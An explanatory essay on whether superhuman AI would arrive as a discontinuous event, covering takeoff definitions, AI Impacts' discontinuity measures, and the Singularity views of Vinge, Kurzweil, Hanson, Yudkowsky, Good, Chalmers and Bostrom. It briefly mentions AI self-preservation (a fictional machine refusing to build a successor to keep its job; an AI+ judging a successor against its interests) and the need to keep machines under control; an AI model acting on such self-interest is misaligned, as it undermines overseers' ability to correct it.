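# Would superhuman AI arrive as a discontinuous event? The Singularity idea and the case for and against it

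## What would make the arrival of superhuman AI a discontinuous event?

The Singularity is a hypothetical event in which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change then becomes too fast for humans to control or foresee. The usual argument for expecting it is recursive self-improvement, a feedback loop: AI systems help build better AI systems, which help build still better ones. Some researchers think such a loop could produce many years of progress in one year. Others expect AI to keep improving more or less as it has, with large effects that take decades to arrive. Much of this dispute is about facts, but some of it is about what "discontinuous" means, so two people could agree on every AI test result for the next thirty years and still disagree about whether superhuman AI arrived discontinuously.

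### Superhuman at what?

"Superhuman" means better than the best humans, but the word tells us little unless we specify the task. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman at long division. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) classifies AI systems by performance and, separately, by the range of tasks they cover. Performance runs from "emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better) through "competent" (at least the 50th percentile of adults who have the skill) and "expert" (at least the 90th) up to "superhuman". Range is either narrow or general, and a general system can do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A program can therefore be superhuman at one game and have no general ability.

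Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that does most intellectual work about as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is a system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), sets a higher bar for superintelligence. Under its definition, a superintelligence reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and it finishes perhaps ten times sooner. The report excludes AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because each is superhuman in only one domain.

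AI skills are also uneven. Today's models already beat people at many things but lack breadth, so Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start. "The arrival of superhuman AI" therefore has no single date. It could mean the first time an AI beat a champion at some game, or the first superintelligence, and the two might be decades apart.

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Here, a fast takeoff takes days to months and a slow one takes years or decades, but usage varies a good deal. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "fast" to mean minutes to days and "slow" to mean decades to centuries. Both usages measure how quickly the machines' abilities change. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated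 Volition* (Gopal P., 2017) stresses that takeoff speed is the rate at which the systems' intelligence changes, whatever people notice in the world around them.

### Four meanings of "discontinuous"

If the best AI system had gained 5 points a year for a decade on a test with no maximum score, at least four different developments could lead someone to call what happened next discontinuous.

A new system might score 50 points more than the last one, after which progress returns to 5 points a year. From here on, "discontinuity" means a sudden jump above the trend like this one.

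Or the pace might change permanently, with the score rising by 15 points a year from then on. A chart of the scores would show a bend but no sudden jump. Even so, after ten years the best system would be 100 points above the old trend.

AI might also advance faster than society can respond. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give an example from biology. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, ship and inject a vaccine.

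Finally, it might become impossible to forecast anything useful beyond a certain point. Accounts of the Singularity often mean this kind of discontinuity. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) describes it as a turning point in human history, and traces the word "singularity" to black holes rather than mathematics. On this view, the turning point may take a few hours or several decades.

Any of the four can happen without the others. A step can be harmless. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, estimates in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* that the Victorian steamship *Great Eastern* advanced ship tonnage by as much as around 400 years of earlier progress, yet humans did not lose control of shipping. A step can also be predictable. A data centre may take its site from no computing power to an enormous amount on its opening day, which its owners announced three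 years before.

A lasting change in the rate of progress can also be minor. If the imaginary score starts to rise by 6 points a year instead of 5, forecasters revise their projections, but little changes for anyone else.

AI could outrun society without breaking any trend. If an ability had doubled every month for years and continued to do so, its growth would be easy to forecast, but it would still increase about 17 million-fold in the two years a parliament might need to pass a law. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, likewise distinguishes a fast takeoff from one that goes much faster than historical extrapolation would have predicted. He separates both from a "concentrated" takeoff, which leaves one group far ahead of everyone else. He notes that a takeoff can be fast and still follow earlier trends, with many groups close together and no AI feedback loop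 behind it. Even what the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls a "slow takeoff" could be fast. It requires only that economic output double over some four-year stretch before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year, which would be extremely rapid by historical standards.

Forecasts can fail even when change is slow and smooth. A quantity that grows by 2% a year is about 7 times larger after a century, while one that grows by 6% a year is about 340 times larger. If nobody can yet tell which rate is right, the hundred-year forecast is nearly worthless, even though there is no sudden jump and society has ample time to adapt. Genewein and colleagues see a version of this problem in AI. AI speeds up research while the remaining research problems get harder, and the outcome depends on the difference between these two rates, which is hard to measure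 early on.

### Sizing a step in years

A 50-point gain may be large on one test but trivial on another, so comparing jumps across tests requires a common unit. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a score had been rising 5 points a year and then rose 50 points at once, the jump would equal ten years of progress.

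The researchers count how many years of progress a new record represents at the past trend, then subtract the years since the last record. In their example, the last record is 600 units and five years old, the trend is 2 units a year, and a new machine reaches 800. The extra 200 units represent a hundred years of progress, so the discontinuity is 95 years. If nothing happened for a century and then a century's expected progress arrived at once, the discontinuity would be zero. The researchers call discontinuities of at least ten years "substantial" and those of at least a hundred years "large".

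A threshold of ten years' worth of progress, which suits ships, is also very demanding in a field that moves as fast as AI. If something doubles every four months, ten years of progress is thirty doublings, or a factor of about a billion. An eightfold leap would count as only one year of progress, though it could matter a great deal to anyone it affected.

The size of a discontinuity also depends on which trend is fitted to the earlier data. If a quantity has lately grown by 5 a year to reach 100, and then jumps to 200, the jump equals 20 years of progress on a straight line but about 14 on a curve that grows 5% a year. The difference can be larger in real cases. For the Royal Navy's largest warships between 1637 and 1876, AI Impacts finds eleven discontinuities of ten to a hundred years in tonnage and six in displacement if the trend is a straight line or a steady percentage. A curve whose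 percentage growth rate keeps rising also fits the data, and it leaves no discontinuity above ten years in either measure. For this reason, AI Impacts calls a discontinuity "robust" only if it clearly departs from a well-established trend. When one jump follows another, it generally starts a new trend instead of expecting the old rate to continue, so a series of jumps comes to be treated as a change in the rate of progress.

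### The measure, the time scale and the observer

AI Impacts uses the cotton gin, a machine that removes the seeds from cotton, to show that one invention can affect many measures, including cotton ginned per minute in perfect laboratory conditions, cotton ginned per worker per day, the cost of a dollar's worth of ginned cotton, and the number of injured workers. A sudden jump in one measure may not appear in the others.

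Steady progress on one measure of AI can produce a leap on another. Suppose a task has ten steps, a system must get all ten right, and its reliability on each step rises from 80% to 90% to 99% over three yearly releases. Its success rate on the whole task then rises from 11% to 35% to 90%. A researcher plotting reliability per step sees steady progress, while a customer who wants the whole task done sees a useless product become useful in two years. Narrow measures seem more prone to such leaps than broad ones. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, surveys earlier studies and finds significant jumps on particular tasks but usually no large, sudden ones in general capabilities.

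Whether a change looks discontinuous depends on the time scale, since a change that takes thirty years looks like a vertical line on a chart of the last ten thousand. It also depends on what the horizontal axis measures, which need not be time. If a company multiplies its computing power by a hundred within a year, its AI may improve abruptly over time and yet stay exactly on trend when plotted against computing power. The assumption of "approximate continuity" in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* rules out large jumps relative to computing power, research effort and data, but leaves open how quickly those inputs might grow.

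Whether progress looks discontinuous also depends on the observer. Staff at a laboratory watch a model improve week by week, while the public first sees it on release day. That delay alone creates no discontinuity, because the public can allow for it. But if progress at the laboratory secretly speeds up from 5 points a year to 25 and the company releases nothing for two years, the next release will be 50 points better than the last. Outsiders expected a gain of 10. They see ten years of progress at the old rate arrive in two, which is an eight-year discontinuity, while the staff saw faster progress but no sudden jump. Chan and colleagues warn that this could happen, since companies use new systems internally first and could automate much of their own research before anyone outside knew.

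### Linear, exponential and super-exponential growth

Linear growth adds the same amount every year. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor every year, so its percentage rate stays constant. In super-exponential growth, the percentage rate keeps rising. All three columns below start at 1. The linear column adds 1 each year, and the exponential column doubles each year. The super-exponential column doubles in the first year, triples in the second, quadruples in the third, and so on.

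| Year | Linear | Exponential | Super-exponential |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 24 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 120 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 720 |

After one year, the three columns are impossible to tell apart. After five, the largest value is 120 times the smallest, yet no column jumps suddenly. Exponential growth has no special moment. Rescaling the axis moves the bend that people point to on such charts, and the bend disappears on a logarithmic axis, where each gridline stands for ten times the one below.

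Hyperbolic growth is more extreme than the growth in the super-exponential column, which stays finite at every date. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into two years, and the quantity passes every bound by the end of them. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. Genewein and colleagues point out that, of these kinds of growth, only hyperbolic growth leads to a singularity in the strict sense, although people now use "the Singularity" for the outcome of any very rapid takeoff. They add that in natural systems friction typically slows the growth long before the singularity date, and the curve flattens into an S.

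### What counts as an intelligence explosion

"Intelligence explosion", the usual name for what a self-improvement loop might set off, is used just as loosely. Chan and colleagues use it for an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reserve the term for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for the milder case in which AI systems are enough to keep AI progress speeding up without more human researchers or computing power. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, defines a software-driven intelligence explosion by almost exactly that milder condition.

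These are different events. A burst that delivered ten years of progress in six months and then stalled would be an explosion for Chan and colleagues but not for Cunningham and colleagues. A self-sustaining but gentle acceleration would meet Tadepalli's definition but not one that requires years of progress within months. So one author's probability for "an intelligence explosion" does not apply to another author's definition.

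Recursive self-improvement would not necessarily make the arrival of superhuman AI discontinuous. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies the term to feedback loops that explode, loops that only speed up progress by some multiple, and loops whose gains soon fizzle out.

From here on, "intelligence explosion" has the meaning that Chan and colleagues give it. Their definition describes something people could observe, unlike infinite capability, which they say is impossible because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware can run only so fast. They acknowledge that the definition is imprecise and leave a more precise one to future work. To give a sense of scale, they note that at ten times today's pace, a year's worth of progress would take about five weeks.

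An explosion of that kind speeds up progress, but whether it counts as a discontinuity depends on how often progress is measured. If the pace rises tenfold, each new point in monthly data is nine months ahead of the old trend. In yearly data, each point is nine years ahead, just under AI Impacts' threshold for a substantial discontinuity. An outsider who learned nothing for two years would then record a jump of eighteen years, which is above the threshold.

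## What does the Singularity idea claim?

Writers have used "Singularity" to mean several different predicted events, only some of which involve a sudden jump. They disagree about what would cause the event, when it would happen and whether anyone could predict what would come after it. Some predictions include dates that could prove them wrong, while others are too vague to test.

### A sentence in an obituary

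The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) introduced the word "singularity" in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his obituary of a fellow mathematician and pioneer of computing. In one sentence, he describes a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue.

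Ulam gives no date for the conversation, and his wording doesn't make clear which man chose the word "singularity", though later writers credit von Neumann. Ulam's sentence does not mention thinking machines. In his 1955 essay *Can We Survive Technology?*, von Neumann worried about geography instead. He argued that the industrial revolution had stayed fairly safe because technology could always spread over more territory, and that this room was running out by the mid-twentieth century.

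The remark is too vague to test as a forecast. It includes no date and no cause more specific than technological progress, and technology can give "the appearance of approaching" something without ever reaching it.

### Vinge and the end of the human era

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made superhuman intelligence the cause of the Singularity. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he argues that people will soon create minds greater than their own, and that the human era will end shortly afterwards. He thinks von Neumann had only "normal progress" in mind. Vinge thinks that without superhuman minds, such progress would bring a glut of technical riches that society would never properly absorb.

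Vinge describes four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might reach it by themselves. A large computer network and its users might together "wake up". People might work so closely with computers that the combination counts as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human brain. The first three routes depend largely on better hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. Given that trend, he wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

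Vinge begins his argument for a sudden change by comparing how fast natural selection and humans solve problems. Natural selection tests solutions through the survival or death of animals. Humans can simulate the results in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such simulations much faster still would, he argues, be as far from us as we are from the lower animals. It could also create more intelligent successors at ever shorter intervals, as the statistician I. J. Good had argued in 1965. Vinge concludes that the Singularity is a point where "our models must be discarded".

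That conclusion goes further than the argument supports. A spectator who cannot guess a chess master's next move can still guess who will win, and we might similarly know some things about a mind far better than ours. Vinge himself expects superhuman minds to communicate at much higher bandwidth than speech allows, and to copy and merge parts of themselves.

Vinge also describes what would happen if he were wrong. A minority at a 1992 workshop suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most researchers believed. If so, the computers of the time could have been ten billion times less powerful than a brain. Vinge writes that hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the increasingly complex design work. People would have very powerful machines, but none would ever become conscious.

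Computing power kept growing, so this sign of failure did not appear. Superhuman intelligence in Vinge's sense has not clearly appeared either, and the period he predicted for it ends in 2030. A defender could still claim that some combination of person and computer had met that deadline, because Vinge thought that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test.

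### Kurzweil's accelerating returns

The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects a similar upheaval without a sudden trigger. In *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defines the Singularity as a future period when technology changes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. He attributes this to a "law of accelerating returns", under which each stage of evolution, first biological and then technological, supplies the means for the next, and a technology attracts more investment in improving it as it becomes cheaper. He expects people to merge with machines rather than be left behind by them.

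Kurzweil estimates that the rate of "paradigm shift", his term for fundamental change in technical approach, doubles every decade. That would make the rate about 1,000 times higher after a century, so he expects about 1,000 times as much progress in the twenty-first century as in the twentieth.

Kurzweil predicts human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity by 2045, and he kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). His test for human-level AI is the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. If computers still could not pass a demanding version of it in 2030, his timetable would be wrong. If the price of computing stopped falling for a long time, that would count against his law of accelerating returns. Some of his nearer forecasts have failed. In 2005 he expected scientists to understand in detail how every region of the human brain works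 within two decades, and they do not.

Kurzweil's Singularity would follow the trend rather than jump above it. He writes that, mathematically, "there is no discontinuity, no rupture", and that growth only looks vertical to people who have not enhanced their minds. If AI Impacts measured the future he predicts against his own curve, it would find a discontinuity of zero years.

He also thought a mathematical singularity unlikely. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* cites a 2003 exchange in which Kurzweil said it was hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. The computer scientists Ray Solomonoff and Hans Moravec had devised models that reach infinity by a fixed date, but Kurzweil preferred an equation that gives doubly exponential growth, in which the growth rate grows exponentially. If a quantity doubled once in the first decade, twice in the second, four times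 in the third and so on, it would double 1,023 times in a century, which would multiply it by a finite number with 308 digits.

### Did Kurzweil choose his milestones to fit?

Kurzweil's best-known historical evidence is a chart of milestones from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. It plots how long ago each milestone occurred against the time until the next one, on logarithmic axes, and the points fall close to a straight line. The obvious objection is that he picked the milestones himself. Kurzweil replies that the same trend appears when he combines fifteen lists from different sources, including the astronomer Carl Sagan and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. The physicist Theodore Modis, who disputes the Singularity, also found the trend after sorting the entries into 28 clusters.

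Using fifteen lists reduces the effect of any one author's quirks, but it does not remove a bias that all the authors share. People know more about recent events and are more likely to consider them important, so almost any list will include more events as it approaches the present.

The chart gives some reason to suspect this bias. Kurzweil counts two billion years from the origin of life, nearly four billion years ago, to the first complex cells. He counts fourteen years from the personal computer, which appeared about thirty years before his book, to the Web. Each gap is about half the time from the earlier milestone to the book's publication. If the pattern continued exactly, the next gaps would be roughly seven, four and two years, and infinitely many milestones would occur by 2005. A historian in 1900 who chose milestones in the same way would have found the gaps shrinking toward zero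 in 1900.

The chart also gives no measure of each milestone's size, so it cannot show whether the Web was as large a step as complex cells. Technology may still be accelerating, and Kurzweil also relies on data on the price and performance of computers, which do not depend on anyone's list of great events. But the long line from the first cells to the Web is weak evidence that the acceleration is a law of nature.

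### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) fits about two million years of estimated world economic output with three modes of growth: hunting, farming and industry. Growth was roughly exponential within each mode, but the economy grew about a hundred times faster in each new mode than in the one before.

Output doubled roughly every 250,000 years under hunting, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. The change to farming sped up growth by a factor of about 280, and the change to industry by a factor of about 60. Another speed-up within that range would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Hanson thought the pattern weakly suggested that a new mode of growth might arrive within the next century. He has since explored one possible cause at length, software copies of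 human brains that could do people's work, but the pattern does not depend on any particular technology.

A new mode of this kind would be a lasting change in the rate of growth, but it could look like a large discontinuity in yearly data. If output began to double every month, it would double twelve times in a year, as many times as it would in 180 years at the industrial rate.

The evidence is thin, though, because it covers only two past transitions and the output figures for prehistory are largely guesses based on population. A century or more of growth at the industrial rate would count against the prediction but not strictly refute it, because Hanson hedged it.

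### Three schools with conflicting claims

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects an intelligence explosion, complained that people kept mixing these ideas together. Yudkowsky (2007) divides them into three schools: accelerating change, which he associates with Kurzweil; the event horizon, with Vinge; and the intelligence explosion, with Good and himself. For each school, he distinguishes a modest core claim from a strong one.

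The Singularity idea combines three compatible core claims. The first is that technological change speeds up further change, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. The second is that minds smarter than ours would make the future stranger than most science fiction. The third is that if technology can improve intelligence, that intelligence can then produce better technology. Someone could believe all three without expecting anything to happen on a particular date.

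The strong versions of the three claims conflict. Suppose computing power per dollar has doubled every year for decades, and the first machine smarter than any human arrives in 2030. Under the accelerating change claim, technology follows smooth curves, so we can forecast about 1,000 times more computing power per dollar in 2040 than in 2030. Under the event horizon claim, we cannot forecast 2040 at all, because predicting what a superhuman mind will do requires being at least as intelligent. Under the intelligence explosion claim, the thousandfold gain should come well before 2040, because the researchers will then think at the speed of transistors instead of neurons.

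Evidence for one school can therefore count against another. If progress in computing stayed on its old curve for ten years after machines took over the research, that would favor Kurzweil's view over Yudkowsky's.

The three schools are more useful for sorting claims than people, because one writer can draw on several schools. Vinge denied that we can see past the Singularity, but he based his dates on a hardware trend and accepted Good's argument for a runaway increase in intelligence. Hanson fits none of the schools neatly. He extrapolates from history, as Kurzweil does, but expects the growth rate to change abruptly, and still thinks economists can say something about what comes afterwards.

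### Is the Singularity a religious idea?

Critics have long described the Singularity as a religious idea in technical language, and some of Kurzweil's predictions do resemble religious ones. He writes that people will be able to live as long as they want, and that intelligence will eventually spread through the matter of the universe, in an epoch he calls "The Universe Wakes Up". The historian Michael Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, argues that visions like this rest on faith, because nobody could confirm or refute a purpose in the whole of history without standing outside it. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the interviewer names Yudkowsky and the geneticist Francis Collins, who believes that Jesus rose from the dead, as examples of clever people who believe preposterous things.

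Yudkowsky had already complained about this reaction, which he calls "apocalyptism". He describes it as a fourth meaning of the Singularity that people invent after missing all three of the actual arguments. The more general reply is that a claim's resemblance to religion does not settle whether it is true. Many religions tell of a great flood, but people would still need to inspect a dam to check an engineer's warning that it will burst.

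The resemblance is still a reason to give believers' confidence little weight, because people who badly want to live forever may accept poor evidence that they soon can. Bess's objection about testability is stronger, but it applies only to some of Kurzweil's claims, such as that the universe has a destiny, and not to his prediction that computers will pass the Turing test, which anyone can check in 2030.

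### "We are in the Singularity"

Since 2025, several heads of AI companies have claimed that the Singularity has begun. *The Gentle Singularity*, by OpenAI's head Sam Altman (2025), opens with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Altman uses language like Vinge's, but Vinge held that forecasts fail at the Singularity. Altman predicts what comes next and expects people to get used to it, as "wonders become routine".

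Altman does take the feedback loop from the older writers. He reports that scientists already describe themselves as two or three times more productive because of AI, and he imagines AI helping researchers do a decade's work in a year or a month. He calls the present situation a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". As Fortune (2025) pointed out, he was describing researchers who use AI to build better AI, and did not claim that the process was fully automated. A decade of AI progress in a month would be an intelligence explosion. The reported productivity gains are much weaker evidence of one, because scientists may misjudge their own output, and a field can produce more work without advancing at the same rate.

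In July 2026 Altman went further and said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". He also described the change as one continuous exponential without a single tipping point, which is closest to Kurzweil's view. Fortune (2026) contrasts Altman's version, which begins while people are still in control and daily life seems normal, with an "unmistakable break" after which progress becomes impossible to predict. It attributes this break to Kurzweil, but the unpredictability is Vinge's claim, and Kurzweil thought the break would be a matter of perspective. Altman's version differs mainly in that it can begin before any of the older writers would have said the Singularity had begun.

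Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, posted "We are in the Singularity" on 22 July 2026. Shivam's *AI singularity explained* includes the post alongside similar remarks from other executives. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, Musk had been making the same argument since January, and later gave the reason that AI is "already superhuman at many things". Good's and Vinge's older claims don't follow from that, because both meant minds that surpass ours in general and then drive progress themselves.

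Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke more carefully when he said in May 2026 that humanity stood "in the foothills of the singularity". Shivam reports that Hassabis described current progress in AI agents as a dress rehearsal, so he was forecasting that the singularity is near.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, makes a fuller case that the Singularity has started. In a lecture at a meeting of the International Monetary Fund on 17 October 2026, printed in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), he quotes Vinge and declares that "The singularity is here". His evidence is that AI has begun to speed up research. He reports that Anthropic's researchers produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years, that AI systems have proposed solutions to long-standing mathematical problems, and that biologists have used AI to design viruses and find candidate drugs.

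Clark therefore accepts Vinge's claim that greater intelligence will speed up progress, but not his claim that the future becomes unforeseeable, since he urges economists and officials to prepare for it. His evidence of more code and some striking results does not yet show that science as a whole is moving faster, and he expects most of the acceleration in the coming years. His claim is at least testable, because he notes that research productivity has fallen for half a century in most countries, and that decline should reverse if he is right.

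In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus finds that the claims of July 2026 meet none of the older definitions. People can still switch AI systems off, have not merged with machines, and can still see some way ahead. Nobody has built Good's machine, which would far surpass every human at every intellectual activity. Marcus adds that, as far as he knows, none of the executives has defined the term. On self-improvement, Axios reports that humans still choose the research goals, check the results and oversee the computing infrastructure. These objections work well against the claim that the Singularity has fully arrived, but less well against the claim that it has begun.

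A comparison Nick Bostrom makes in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* could help Altman. He likens the Singularity to a black hole, where someone falling in can cross the event horizon without noticing any change but can never return. If AI is like that, life in 2026 could feel normal whether or not we have crossed. Physicists can calculate where a black hole's horizon lies from its mass and spin, but nobody has a comparable calculation for AI. Anyone who says we have passed the point of no return must therefore explain why progress can no longer be stopped or slowed, and the usual explanation is Good's feedback loop.

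## Why would one superhuman machine set off an intelligence explosion?

Most arguments for an intelligence explosion go back to a few sentences in I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one far better than any person at all intellectual work. He argues that such a machine could design even better machines, so there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. He calls the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

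### Good's argument in five steps

Set out as premises and conclusions, the argument runs as follows.

1. Someone builds a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the machine can design better machines than any human can.
4. Those machines can design better ones still, and the process repeats.
5. So machine intelligence explodes and leaves human intelligence far behind.

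The first four steps fit together fairly well. If people designed the first machine, and it is a better designer than they are, it should be able to design something better than itself. But an explosion does not follow, because the gains may shrink. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better, the successor designs one that is 5% better, the next gain is 2.5%, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, but none is more than about 21% better than the first.

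The process could also be too slow to be an explosion. If each machine is 10% better than the one before but takes twice as long to design, and the first takes a year, then ten rounds take 1,023 years and make the machines only 2.6 times better.

Good therefore has to assume, though he never says so, that each gain makes the next one at least as large or as quick. Some later definitions of an intelligence explosion include this assumption. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and defined an explosion to them as AI developing more advanced AI, which develops still more advanced AI "faster and better than the last time". Under that definition, anyone who agrees that an explosion will happen has already accepted the assumption that most needs evidence.

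Good also assumes that a better design soon becomes a better machine. But someone has to make the chips, supply the power and test the result, and these steps may take longer than the design work, however brilliant the designer.

He also compares the machine with any single person, whereas thousands of people help design a modern computer and its software. A machine could beat each of them at their own job and still work more slowly than all of them together. People could run many copies of it, but only as many as their computers can support.

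Finally, the machine has to actually make the improvements. Good mentions a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He replies that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

### Where Good's argument starts

Good's argument begins with a machine already far above human level, a superintelligence in the terms used here. His five steps therefore describe what would happen after a takeoff and do not explain the takeoff itself.

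Good addresses the earlier stage with a remark about cost. B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains by having children. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the cost. If so, there would be almost no gap between human-level AI and superintelligence. He gives no calculation to support the figure.

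He also thought that an ultraintelligent machine would probably use a very large artificial neural network, the type of system behind today's leading AI. He considered it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century, but nobody did.

### Chalmers's reconstruction

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) adds a stage that Good skips. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++.

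He gives two reasons to expect AI. The brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate one closely on a computer. And evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it much faster.

The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers argues that they will probably use an "extendible method", meaning one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction is not extendible, because it creates human-level intelligence but can't easily be improved to produce more intelligent children. Making a brain emulation more accurate also doesn't make it more intelligent than the original brain. Machine learning does look extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Companies now build their leading systems with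 machine learning, which makes this step of the argument look stronger than it did in 2010.

Chalmers argues from AI+ to AI++ using a premise that Good left out. This premise, which he calls the proportionality thesis, is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine can design one that is 10% more intelligent than itself, 49 rounds are enough for a hundredfold gain. For Chalmers's argument to work, the thesis only has to hold for enough rounds to reach superintelligence, and for one type of system that people can build.

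His evidence for the thesis is thin. He writes that a small advantage in design ability allowed Alan Turing to design a computer, when an average person would have designed nothing of importance. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) objects that this example comes from the very start of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it is weak evidence about much later rounds of self-improvement. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but far worse at designing computers. If so, intelligence and design ability do not rise together even among humans.

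The thesis also depends on how people measure intelligence. Suppose four successive machines score 100, 200, 400 and 800. Each scores twice as high as the last, but on a logarithmic scale they improve by equal steps, and each step is a smaller percentage of the total. Chalmers accepts that rescaling can make the thesis fail, and asks for a scale that matches our intuitions about intelligence. He also offers a version that needs no general measure of intelligence, only one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and others people care about. The link may be weak in some cases, so an explosion in programming ability might bring better science without more wisdom.

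### Defeaters and time limits

Chalmers claims only that superintelligence will come "absent defeaters", his term for anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. A war could destroy the necessary technology, or energy and money could run out. People might not want to build AI+, or governments might ban it. An AI+ might also decide that creating a successor was against its own interests.

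He thinks the most likely obstacle is a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention. But when he discussed a ban with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the US government would not try to stop the research, because a foreign power might then build such a machine first.

Even without defeaters, his premises are compatible with a slow takeoff, because he allows centuries for AI to arrive and decades for each later step. To argue for a faster takeoff, he adds that AI+ systems will probably run on much faster hardware than the brain.

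Chalmers distinguishes a "speed explosion" from an intelligence explosion, and *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) draws a similar distinction. If all the members of a society sped up together, they could experience progress at its normal pace while people outside saw centuries of change in a short time. This could be as disruptive for the people outside as an intelligence explosion, even if nobody inside had become more intelligent.

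### Bostrom's formula

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes the same process as a ratio, which Thorstad sets out as follows:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit. If recalcitrance is 10, then 100 units of effort a year raise intelligence by 10 units a year.

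Suppose an AI system does all its own design work, so its optimisation power always equals its intelligence, which starts at 100 points. Each time its intelligence doubles, recalcitrance halves in one case and quadruples in the other.

| Intelligence | Recalcitrance, falling case | Points gained per year | Recalcitrance, rising case | Points gained per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
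| 200 | 5 | 40 | 40 | 5 |
| 400 | 2.5 | 160 | 160 | 2.5 |
| 800 | 1.25 | 640 | 640 | 1.25 |

With falling recalcitrance, the first doubling takes 5 years and the second 2.5, and intelligence would pass any limit within 10 years. With rising recalcitrance, the first doubling takes 15 years, the second 60 and the third 240, because the problem gets harder faster than the system gets better at design. If recalcitrance stayed at 10, intelligence would grow by about 10% a year.

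We can't use the formula to decide which case is realistic, because recalcitrance is just a name for how hard the next improvement is. Bostrom assumes falling recalcitrance in his own model, where intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18. To justify this, he supposes that AI systems were doubling in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort, which he says would roughly match the record of computer hardware and software. Steady doubling means that the same effort adds more capacity each year, so recalcitrance must be falling.

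Thorstad replies that the effort was not constant. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to maintain that pace grew eighteenfold.

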